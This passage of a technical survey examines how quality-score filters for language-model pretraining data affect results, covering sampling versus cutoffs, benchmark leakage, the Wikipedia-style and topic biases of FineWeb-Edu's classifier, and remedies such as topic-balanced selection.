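Scores vary as much by source as by subject. When Idahl and colleagues labeled four collections of German text, 7.4% of the documents in a collection of PDFs had high educational value, compared with 0.6% of ordinary web pages. A filter that kept only documents at this level would leave few ordinary web pages in the corpus, though that may be what the developer wants.

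Whether languages need separate cutoffs depends on the criterion. In one six-language comparison, educational value and reasoning varied less between languages than commercial bias did. A cutoff for commercial bias that suits one language could therefore be too strict or too lenient in another, even if a shared cutoff for educational value works fairly well.

A developer can adjust for language by keeping the same share of pages in each language instead of requiring the same score. Suppose 20% of German pages and 10% of Finnish pages score at least 3. Keeping the top 20% in both languages corrects the error if the judge underrates Finnish, but if the Finnish pages really are worse, half of those kept will fall below the standard. The developer can't determine which case applies from the scores alone.

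Datology AI, a company that curates training data, reports that tailoring its methods to each language improved results by up to 16.9% over uncurated text. Because the baseline was uncurated, this figure doesn't measure how much better separate cutoffs are than a shared one.

### Sampling instead of cutting

With a cutoff, a tiny scoring error can decide whether a page is used for training at all. Sampling reduces this effect by making a page's chance of selection rise with its score. OpenAI used this kind of sampling for GPT-3. Data-Juicer's *Data Scoring*, documentation for an open data-processing toolkit, reports that a rebuilt GPT-3 classifier kept 3.22% of Common Crawl with a fixed cutoff but only 1.41% with random sampling. The sampling rule probably dropped many pages just above the cutoff.

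CuraWeb used sampling for its final selection. Li and colleagues gave each document a combined score of 0.6 times its content value plus 0.4 times its diversity, which is higher for documents unlike the rest of the corpus. They rescaled this to a number *x* between 0 and 1 and made the chance of selection proportional to

xⁿ / (1 + e^(−k(x − a))).

The power *n* increases the advantage of high scores. The denominator acts as a soft cutoff around the score *a*, and a larger *k* makes it sharper. For example, if *n* = 2, *k* = 20 and *a* = 0.5, a document with *x* = 0.8 is about 33 times as likely to be selected as one with *x* = 0.4. Without the soft cutoff, it would be 4 times as likely. In the team's tests, replacing this method with uniform sampling lowered benchmark results.

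Marin's Datakit pipeline, which Held described in September 2026, learns the sampling rates from training runs. It began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. After removing duplicates and benchmark answers, it sorted the documents into 200 buckets by combining 40 topics with five quality bands, whose thresholds were set by content type. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each bucket's sampling weight.

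Buckets are more flexible than Meta-rater's weighted total because they let quality matter more in one topic than in another. For example, the regression could give more weight to mediocre mathematics than to excellent celebrity news. It can also keep some poor text, which Held considers useful because models will encounter messy writing. However, a thousand runs for 200 buckets is only about five runs per weight, so some weights may be quite uncertain. The method also assumes that a mixture that works for small models will work for a large one.

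Other evidence supports treating topic and quality together. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports that choosing the mix of topics and formats improves the results of existing quality filters. It also finds that quality filters change this mix as a side effect.

Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes Datakit, Marin's system for curating and mixing training data, and announces the project's largest model, with 535 billion parameters. According to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, the model finished training on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The team updated the data mixture during the run, so the initial mixture weights determined only part of what the model read.

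## Whether filtering by score produces better models

A filter can reproduce its judge's scores accurately and still select text that makes a model worse. The usual check is a downstream test, which compares the benchmark results of two models that have the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, but from differently selected text. Any difference larger than the noise should come from the filter.

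Benchmarks can miss small differences between filters. Hugging Face chose benchmarks that give a clear signal even with small models, and capped the longer ones at 1,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead on a single benchmark could easily be due to chance. Averages over several benchmarks are steadier. Hugging Face considers human ratings of the models' writing arguably the most reliable method, but too expensive to repeat for every filter.

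### The first results, from 2024

In its main test of FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face trained models with 1.82 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the score rose from 8 points above guessing to 12. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that training on 38 billion tokens of filtered text gave results comparable to training on 350 billion unfiltered tokens.

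The gains were uneven. In Hugging Face's shorter runs of 8 billion tokens, cutoffs above 3 improved knowledge and reasoning scores but clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of practical know-how. In the longer training run, even a cutoff of 3 slightly lowered the HellaSwag score. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language model, found a similar split between two filters. FineWeb-Edu was better for MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA (another science test), while DCLM's text was better for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the first three tests.

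Wettig and colleagues tested each of QuRating's four criteria separately. For each one, they selected 30 billion tokens from a pool of 260 billion and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Every selection had the same proportions of Wikipedia, books, web pages and other sources, so a criterion couldn't produce a better model just by selecting more Wikipedia. They either took only the top-rated documents or sampled documents with probability proportional to e^(rating/2). When sampling, a document rated one standard deviation above another is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen.

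| Criterion | Average of ten tests, sampling | Average of ten tests, top-rated only | Three commonsense tests, top-rated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.9 | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| Writing style | 45.0 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 | 45.8 | 51.7 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 54.9 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 | 43.9 | 48.7 |

Sampling by educational value improved the results on all ten tests. The model did about as well as one that averaged 46.8 after training on 50% more text, selected at random. After instruction tuning, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on randomly selected text 57.3% of the time. Taking only the top-rated documents was riskier. Doing so with ratings for required expertise lowered the score on the commonsense tests by 6.3 points.

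Selecting for writing style hardly helped. Yet Zhuang and colleagues used the same criterion, model size and number of tokens, with a different set of benchmarks, and gained 2 points over random selection. Results for a single criterion therefore depend a good deal on the details of the test. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained on the same random text sorted by required expertise. The average rose by 0.6 points with the easiest text first and by 0.5 with the hardest first. Perhaps any sorted order helps, but half a point may also be within the noise.

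### Repeating strictly filtered German text

In languages with less web text than English, strict filtering may force a developer to choose between repeating good pages and adding worse ones. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested this choice with their German filters for coherence, information value and educational quality. Each model had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so small selections had to be repeated. The table gives the average scores on six German benchmarks.

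| Training text | Different tokens available | Passes through the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3 | 38.6 |
| Passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Aleph Alpha's filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Training on text that passed all three filters scored 4.9 points higher than training on random pages, even though the filtered text was repeated more than three times. With 1 billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points. A model that started on random pages and switched to the filtered text halfway through training scored 37.6, so early exposure to more varied text didn't help.

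Earlier research had found that the benefit of repeating text starts to shrink after about four passes. The team therefore doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes through the filtered text. The filtered model gained another 0.9 points, while the random model gained 0.4 from 100 billion tokens of new text. A filtered model with 1 billion parameters gained 2.1 points.

The comparison is slightly unequal because each training set had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The one for the filtered text needed fewer tokens per word (1.32 against 1.49), so the filtered model was trained on about 13% more words for the same number of tokens. This can't explain much of the lead, since doubling the amount of random text added less than half a point.

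Filtering also improved the model's answers to instructions. After the same instruction training, the 350-million-parameter model answered 14.4% of 1,000 prompts correctly if it had trained on the filtered text, compared with 9.1% if it had trained on random pages. Three judge models graded the answers. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, had also scored the pages used to train the filters, so its grades might have been biased toward text like its own selections. But the relative gains were larger under the other two judges.

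Models trained on pages chosen by Aleph Alpha's filter, which sorts pages by grammar and style, did worse than models trained on unfiltered pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that labeled the filter's pages. The chosen pages were also much shorter, averaging 296 tokens against 786 for random pages, so it is unclear whether the labels, the criteria or the length caused the poor result.

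### Gaperon: better prose and weaker benchmark scores

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, wanted French and English models that were less specialized in benchmark tasks, so they avoided an educational rubric. They had Llama-3.1-70B rate pages as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, then had a student model rate the whole corpus. The faucet post would probably do well under this rubric because it is accurate and useful.

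In a small downstream test, the team trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The two strongest models were trained on the top 10% of pages under the new rubric and on FineWeb-Edu. The other two were trained on unfiltered text and on a looser selection.

The full-size models were disappointing on benchmarks. The version with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.0 on six English tests, compared with 77.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 76.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. It did better at writing, however. Godey and colleagues gave several models the beginnings of stories, French news articles, French book summaries and recent research abstracts, and had Llama-3.3-70B judge the continuations. A later version of the 8-billion-parameter model clearly beat similar models on both French collections. It also beat OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 on research abstracts, although those two models scored much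 higher on science and knowledge tests.

The Gaperon paper concludes that filtering for linguistic quality improves prose but leads to weak benchmark results. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the final comparison is not a downstream test and the rival models differed in design, training methods and amount of data. Gaperon was also trained on French, so only 54 to 65% of its tokens were English, and its training text included FineWeb-Edu. In the one test where only the selection differed, the new rubric matched the educational one fairly well.

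Godey and colleagues list other possible causes, including lower-precision arithmetic and frequent changes to the data mixture, but doubt that these mattered much. Part of the advantage in the writing results may come from a bias the two Llama models share, since one chose the training pages and a closely related one judged the prose.

### Filters that favor leaked test questions

Many benchmark questions are on the web, often with answers, and some end up in training text. A model trained on that text may reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Godey and colleagues warn that quality filters can make this problem worse. They hid 35 benchmark questions with solutions among 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents.

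DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions high, but Gaperon's did not. The first two probably ranked them high because DCLM's positive examples were questions with short, direct answers, and text that suits a classroom scores well under FineWeb-Edu's rubric. DCLM keeps the top 10% of documents, so if all the benchmark questions that leaked into the data are among them, their share of the training text rises about tenfold. With a 5% cutoff, it would rise about twentyfold.

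This shows that filters can concentrate leaked benchmark questions, but not how much of the gain in benchmark scores comes from them. The team found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's training text, which includes DCLM's data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. OLMo-2-7B and Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model each did 6.2 points better on those questions than on the rest. Every other model tested also did better on them, so the copied questions may be easier or cover more familiar facts.

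The team then deliberately leaked test questions into the last phase of training. The model matched the overall level of Qwen-2-7B only when those questions made up 16% of the text. Accidental leaks are far rarer, so they probably explain only a small part of most models' scores. But leaks early in training may have a stronger effect, because other research has found that models can memorize such text completely.

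### Removing junk or finding the best pages

It is natural to assume that a filter works by finding text that resembles good examples. Researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford tested this for reference-corpus classifiers. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain, an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document *x* the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

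where the two probabilities measure how common such a document is in the trusted text and on the ordinary web. The score rises with the likelihood ratio, p_trusted(x) / p_web(x).

Suppose physics lessons make up 1% of the trusted text and 0.1% of the web. Their ratio is 10 and their score is 0.91. If news articles make up 10% of the trusted text and 5% of the web, their ratio is 2 and their score is 0.67. The filter ranks the physics lessons higher even though the trusted text contains ten times as much news as physics. To score well, a document must resemble the trusted text and be unlike the ordinary web.

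The team trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each, using five different trusted sets and a range of cutoffs. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose as the filters became stricter. But accuracy dropped at the strictest cutoff when the trusted set consisted of math pages, probably because the selected text was too specialized.

The researchers also measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on the trusted text. If filters worked by finding similar text, this loss should also have kept falling as filtering became stricter. With four of the five trusted sets, it fell at first and then rose. For two of those four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did. With the fifth set, ARC-Easy itself, stricter filtering improved both measures.

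The likelihood ratio explains how accuracy and loss can both rise. Trusted text also contains ordinary material, which the filter scores low because such material is common on the web. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions of the top tenth and made its predictions of the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Models trained on data chosen to match the whole trusted set predicted that set better but did worse on the benchmark, except when the benchmark itself was used as the trusted set.

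The researchers conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. This is strongly supported by one result, where models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the text of the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

Other results fit the advice less well. Accuracy often kept rising at very strict settings, although it should have leveled off once the junk was gone if filters only removed junk. In one experiment, the team kept the top 20% of web text, used it as the trusted set for a new filter, and then kept only the top 1% of the web under that filter. Training on the 20% gave 50.1% accuracy, and training on the 1% gave 53.8%. The team presents this as filtered text beating trusted text, but the "trusted" text was itself loosely filtered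 web text, so the experiment may only show that a strict filter beat a loose one.

#### How far this applies to rubrics

The formula doesn't apply to rubric filters. A judge model compares each page separately with a description, so a page loses no points for being common on the web. If half the web consisted of excellent physics lessons, a judge using a rubric would still give them high scores, while a reference-corpus classifier would score them lower.

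Rubric filters can improve benchmark results while making a model worse at predicting text. When Wettig and colleagues trained only on the top-rated educational documents, the average benchmark score rose by 1.8 points, but the narrow selection also raised perplexity (lower is better) on a sample of the original corpus from 8.96 to 10.59. Sampling documents instead of taking only the top-rated ones avoided this and gave a perplexity of 8.91.

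In the German test, the coherence filter, which mainly rejects jumbled text and fragments, accounted for 2.1 of the 4.9 points gained by using all three filters. This suggests that a little under half of the improvement came from removing junk, and the rest from choosing among pages that were already coherent.

### Whether educational filters teach to the test

Educational filters may succeed partly because the benchmarks resemble school exams. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives higher scores to material useful for teaching the same subjects. Godey and colleagues cite evidence that much of FineWeb-Edu's success comes from selecting topics and formats that match the benchmarks, such as science and academic writing.

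FineWeb-Edu's losses also fit this explanation. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a site of practical guides. Like the faucet post, many such guides would probably fall below FineWeb-Edu's cutoff. A model trained on fewer of these guides should be worse at predicting the next step in one.

The German study allows a closer check of the argument because it includes both a coherence filter and an outside filter that selected pages similar to knowledge benchmarks and instruction data. Each model in this table has 350 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

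| Benchmark | Random | Coherent | Educational | Similar to benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 41.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 46.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 41.0 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| MMLU (exams) | 27.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 37.2 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 39.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.4 |

Training on educational text produced higher scores on the school and exam questions than training on text that was merely coherent, with a gap of 8 points on ARC-Easy. It had no real advantage on HellaSwag and did worse on LAMBADA. So the argument seems right that most of the gain beyond removing junk comes from tests that resemble school exams.

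But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on benchmark-like pages did worse than the one trained on educational pages on all three school and exam tests. The educational model also did better on instructions, which included creative writing, coding and factual questions. It answered 14.2% correctly, compared with 12.4% for the coherence model and 9.4% for the benchmark-like one. In QuRating's tests, sampling by educational value helped with commonsense as well as knowledge.

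It is also fine for a model to learn what a test covers if people need that knowledge. A page that explains photosynthesis should help a model answer questions about photosynthesis, whether they come from a student or a benchmark. Developers do harm when they use exam scores to set a cutoff for all text, because those scores don't measure what the model has lost in fiction, conversation or practical advice. Measuring how well models predict many kinds of text, as Liang did for Generative Curation, would reveal more of these losses.

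### A higher ceiling or faster learning

If a model trained on filtered text leads after 100 billion tokens, it might keep its lead forever, or the model trained on unfiltered text might catch up with more training. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines these possibilities precisely. Let E_n be a model's error on the target task after *n* training examples. Selection can bring advancement, acceleration or both. It brings advancement if it lowers the limit that E_n approaches as *n* grows, and acceleration if the model reaches some level of error with fewer examples.

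In theory, filtering can improve a model only if the training text and the target have different distributions. If the distributions are the same, training on unfiltered text already minimizes the target error in the long run, so no selection can lower it further. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible model, and real training has neither.

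The team tested the claim by training models with 160 million parameters on seven text sources, comparing five methods for choosing the mix against an equal mix. When the target was also an equal mix, the five methods ended with perplexities of 19.7 to 20.2 (lower is better), against 19.7 for the equal mix. One method led by 3.5 points partway through training but lost that lead by the end. When the target was Common Crawl text, which was excluded from the training sources, all five methods stayed well ahead, with perplexities of about 40 to 41 against 49.2 for the equal mix.

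A second experiment selected math pages to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Training on the whole pool gave an average of 17.2% on eight benchmarks. Selecting pages from that pool with a method guided by a sample of the pool itself gave 17.5%, while guiding the same method with math problems and their solutions gave 31.3%. The gain in benchmark scores therefore depended on giving the method examples of the kind of text that the tests required.

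Wang and colleagues did not test rubric filters, but their argument suggests that a rubric favoring explanations could raise the best performance a model can reach on exams, because web pages differ greatly from exam questions. Such a rubric can't raise the best performance at predicting ordinary web text, because random web pages are already the ideal training data for that. This is consistent with the higher perplexity of models trained only on QuRating's top-rated documents.

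The 2024 results don't show whether filtering produces a better final model or only makes learning faster. The filter had the same benefit as 50% more data at one point in training, but the unfiltered model might catch up later. The German study is better evidence. Its filtered model was 4.9 points ahead after 100 billion tokens and 5.4 points ahead after 200 billion. If the filter only made learning faster, the lead should eventually shrink, and it had not started to. But 200 billion tokens is a short run by current standards.

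In longer runs, repetition could itself create a difference between models. When Wang and colleagues limited their pool to 300 million tokens, models overfitted the small sources: they learned the repeated text too closely and predicted new text from those sources less well. Methods that set the mix of sources helped by drawing on the small ones less often. A strict filter increases repetition because it leaves a smaller pool. The German models showed no harm after seven passes, and Aynetdinov and colleagues cite an English study in which up to ten passes through strictly filtered text could beat one pass through a pool ten times larger. A run of 15 trillion tokens would need between 11 and 12 passes through FineWeb-Edu, more than in either study.

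## Preference for encyclopaedic style and certain topics

A page's wording and subject affect its score from an educational filter, which is supposed to select pages for what they teach. A useful page can fail because it is chatty or because it is about film rather than physics. In its 2024 report on FineWeb, Hugging Face warned developers not to equate "clean" text with Wikipedia-style text. Two researchers in Warsaw have since tested whether the FineWeb-Edu student classifier favors that style.

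### Rewriting 100,000 pages in Wikipedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three student classifiers. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two came from the Nemotron-CC project, one trained on scores from Mixtral and the other on scores from Nemotron.

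| Student classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, copying Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, copying Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or lower in their original form. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6% and reports just over 7% for the student that copies Mixtral, so 6% is probably right.

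Six percent is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 8% of pages. If few pages moved the other way, rewriting all of FineWeb in this style would nearly double the number that pass. With a cutoff of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still passed. The other two figures are harder to apply because Nemotron-CC ranks pages against each other instead of using a fixed cutoff of 3.

One page, a customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips, originally scored 0.52. The rewritten version adds a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", but otherwise reports much the same experience. It scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes the filter. The score of a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a classroom activity about binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

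Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used a classifier to sort FineWeb pages into 26 domains, took 20,000 pages from each, and scored the original and rewritten versions with the FineWeb-Edu student. The rewritten pages had a higher average score in every domain. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original.

The researchers also warn that people could exploit this preference to get their own material into training data.

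### Whether the rewritten pages are better

A higher score is a mistake only if the rewritten page is no better for teaching than the original. Coherence and a clear, consistent style are criteria in FineWeb-Edu's rubric, so a rewrite that organises rambling notes deserves more points. Better organisation can't justify the tea review's score, since neither version covers a school subject, but it could justify many smaller increases.

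The rewriting also changed more than style. The new version of the binary code activity ends by recommending it to educators, although the instructions banned new content. Rewriting can also remove typos and leftover menu text. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriting model that removes such leftovers but keeps a page's style and genre, and its rewrites also score higher on a fastText quality classifier. Some of the increase in the Warsaw study may therefore come from this kind of cleanup. Added information probably explains less of it, because *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that Wikipedia-style rewrites convey much the same meaning as the originals without adding to it.

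Training experiments give the objection some support. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Training on high-scoring FineWeb pages alone gave an average of 11.8 on 12 benchmarks. When Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages made up half the text, the average was 13.1. However, all of these pages had scored 4 or 5 before rewriting, while the Warsaw study is about pages that originally failed. Other formats, including tutorials (14.3) and math problems (15.3), worked better than Wikipedia style. *Synthetic Data Needs Recipes Not Bigger Generators*, Buteau's summary of the same experiments, reports that rewriting text into some of the formats that trained the best models lowered its quality scores. A higher educational score therefore doesn't reliably indicate better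 training text.

The best evidence on rewriting low-scoring pages comes from Portuguese. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) rewrote pages in four styles, one of them encyclopedic, and continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on the originals and rewrites together. Adding rewrites of pages with educational or science scores above 2.5 improved the model's result by 3.4 points over the originals alone, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For pages that scored between 0.5 and 2, the gain was only 0.5 points, and the model still did worse than one trained on the unrewritten high-scoring pages.

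This suggests that rewriting does little for pages the filter is meant to reject. But the team ran each experiment only once, and a smaller 1.1-billion-parameter model did not show the same pattern. The average for all low-scoring pages may also hide a minority that improved a lot, and those could be the pages that cross the cutoff.

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) attributes part of the benefit of rewritten text to styles that resemble the benchmarks, so a higher benchmark score wouldn't prove that a model learns more from a page.

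A proper control would add a third version of each page, tidied up by the same model but kept in its original style. The tea review would lose its typos but keep its first-person voice. People unaware of the study's purpose would rate all three versions, and developers would train models on equal amounts of each. Developers could also run the test in reverse by rewriting encyclopedia articles as chatty posts. If people find the posts as instructive as the articles but the filter scores the posts lower, the filter is penalizing their style.

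### Bias in the judge and bias in the student

A student classifier that prefers encyclopaedic style may have copied the preference from its judge or developed it on its own. Developers need to know which, because a copied preference requires a different judge or rubric, while one that originated in the student requires a different student.

To look for bias in the judge, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 pages under the FineWeb-Edu rubric. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the judge's. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer model than the one Hugging Face had used. The researchers conclude that a significant part of the problem starts with the judge.

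However, the researchers chose the 100 pages from those whose student scores differed most between the original and rewritten versions, and they balanced the selection so that each of the judge's scores was about equally common. Because the sample was not random, the result shows how the judge treats unusual pages but is little evidence of its average error on the web.

The second step would produce a gap even with an unbiased judge. Suppose people and the judge both give the whole corpus an average of 1.2, their scores vary by the same amount, and the correlation between them is 0.7. If all six scores are equally common in the sample, the judge's average there is 2.5. The average from people would be

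1.2 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.2) = 2.1,

or 0.4 points lower. This happens because pages with high scores from the judge include many that it overrated by chance. Under these assumptions, selection alone accounts for about half of the 0.77 points. The study also doesn't report separate human ratings for the original and rewritten versions, so it can't show that style caused the rest.

The three students all use the same embedding model, but rewriting raised the average score by 0.30 for FineWeb-Edu's student and by 0.41 and 0.43 for the other two. The difference must come from the judges' labels or from how the developers trained the students, so the choice of judge may well affect how strong the preference is.

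A small classifier can also learn an irrelevant feature when no judge is involved. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a reference-corpus classifier on trusted texts that were shorter than the web pages used for comparison. It learned to use length as a sign of quality until the team chose web pages of similar length. A student could make the same mistake with style if most of the pages its judge scored highly read like encyclopedia articles.

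To separate the two sources of bias, a developer would have people, the judge and the student all score the same versions of each page. The averages below are invented, for a set of how-to posts like the faucet post:

| Version | People | Judge | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Tidied, still chatty | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia style | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Tidying raises the average scores from people, the judge and the student by 0.3 each, so the filter should reward it. Changing the text to Wikipedia style adds another 0.1 to people's average, 0.4 to the judge's and 0.6 to the student's. The judge therefore scores the style 0.3 points too high, and the student adds another 0.2. The Warsaw study measured only the student's scores for the original and Wikipedia-style versions on a large scale.

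### Topics gained and lost

Educational filters also change the mix of topics in a corpus. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Hugging Face grouped 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu by similarity and compared the sizes of the groups. The filter greatly increased the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), GPT-4o mini sorted samples from seven corpora by theme and put many FineWeb-Edu texts under science and education.

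*Organize the Web* gives the most detailed figures. It sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, then selected about 30 billion tokens with FineWeb-Edu's student and the same amount with DCLM's classifier. The table shows each category's percentage of the text.

| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's student | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
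| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Format: neutral reference article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Format: tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Format: personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Format: user review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Since each filter kept about 15% of the text, these shares imply that FineWeb-Edu's student kept 58% of the science text and 3% of the entertainment text. It also kept 63% of the reference articles, a format that includes Wikipedia. Real pages thus show the same pattern as the rewritten ones, although reference articles may also contain more material worth teaching. The student kept 28% of tutorials but only 8% of text about home and hobbies, so the faucet post's format raises its chance of being kept and its topic lowers it.

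The change in topics affects what a model learns. Hugging Face compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on various texts, where lower is better:

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia: history by region | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Wikipedia: sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia: arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
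| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The Wikipedia rows help to separate the effect of topic from that of style. Articles about mathematics and films follow the same house style, yet filtering made the model better at predicting the mathematics articles and much worse at predicting the film articles. A preference for encyclopedic writing can't explain this difference, which is probably due to the loss of entertainment pages.

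Such losses aren't necessarily errors, because a filter for educational value should prefer science to celebrity gossip. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz regard the topic preference as a problem mainly for developers whose model will be used in one of the neglected areas. But the filter does make an error when it rejects a good explanation of film editing because most pages about film are gossip.

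The same rubric can also produce a different skew in another language. Negoiță and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu scale to filter Romanian text. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in both languages, but the Romanian filter increased that share and the English filter reduced it. The filtered Romanian text also had much less science and more finance and business than the filtered English text. Romanian food pages may be more instructive than English ones, or the Romanian judge and student may score them more leniently. Developers therefore have to measure the skew for each filter.

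#### How much of the benefit comes from the mix

*Organize the Web* also tested whether FineWeb-Edu's student helps by finding better pages or just by changing the mix of topics and formats. The comparison used a training set with the same mix as the filtered text, but with pages chosen at random within each category. Training on unfiltered text gave an average score of 51.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8 for the randomly chosen pages and 54.2 for the filtered text. Matching the mix recovered 84% of the filter's gain. For DCLM's classifier it recovered only 35%, so that filter depends more on which pages it picks within a category.

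The matched mix also raised perplexity on held-out web text less than the filter did, from 12.1 without filtering to 12.9, compared with 14.7 for the filter. For FineWeb-Edu, then, choosing pages within categories added little to the benchmark average and accounted for most of the loss in predicting ordinary web text. This was one experiment with models of about a billion parameters, and a larger model might benefit more from the choice of individual pages.

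### Reducing both preferences

One remedy is to compare pages only with others of the same kind. In a further experiment, *Organize the Web* first set how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then used FineWeb-Edu's student to pick the best pages within each combination. The benchmark average rose from 54.2 to 56.2. On HellaSwag, where the ordinary filter did worse than no filter, the score rose from 56.0 to 62.5, while MMLU stayed about the same. The researchers had tuned the mix on separate questions from these two benchmarks, but most of the other seven improved too. Marin's Datakit applies a similar idea with its topic buckets.

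Sorting documents by topic alone would leave the style preference in place, because an encyclopaedic article about faucets would still score higher than a chatty post about them. Sorting by format as well should help, since the filter would then compare the post mainly with other tutorials or personal blogs.

Developers still have to decide how much of each category they want. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, combines an educational score with sampling from topic clusters so that important subjects stay covered as the cutoff gets stricter. But the clusters it chose include science and technical documentation, so this method protects subjects that educational filters already favor and doesn't protect film or travel. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues gave their student classifier a second output that predicts a page's domain, so they can measure which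 domains each filtering step cuts before deciding whether to correct the imbalance.

Another remedy is for the rubric to score what a page explains separately from how it is written, instead of combining both in a single total as FineWeb-Edu does. The rubric could tell the judge not to lower the content score for jokes or first-person writing. Using a separate prompt for each score would limit halo effects. But the judge may not follow the instruction, so a developer would still have to test whether it does.

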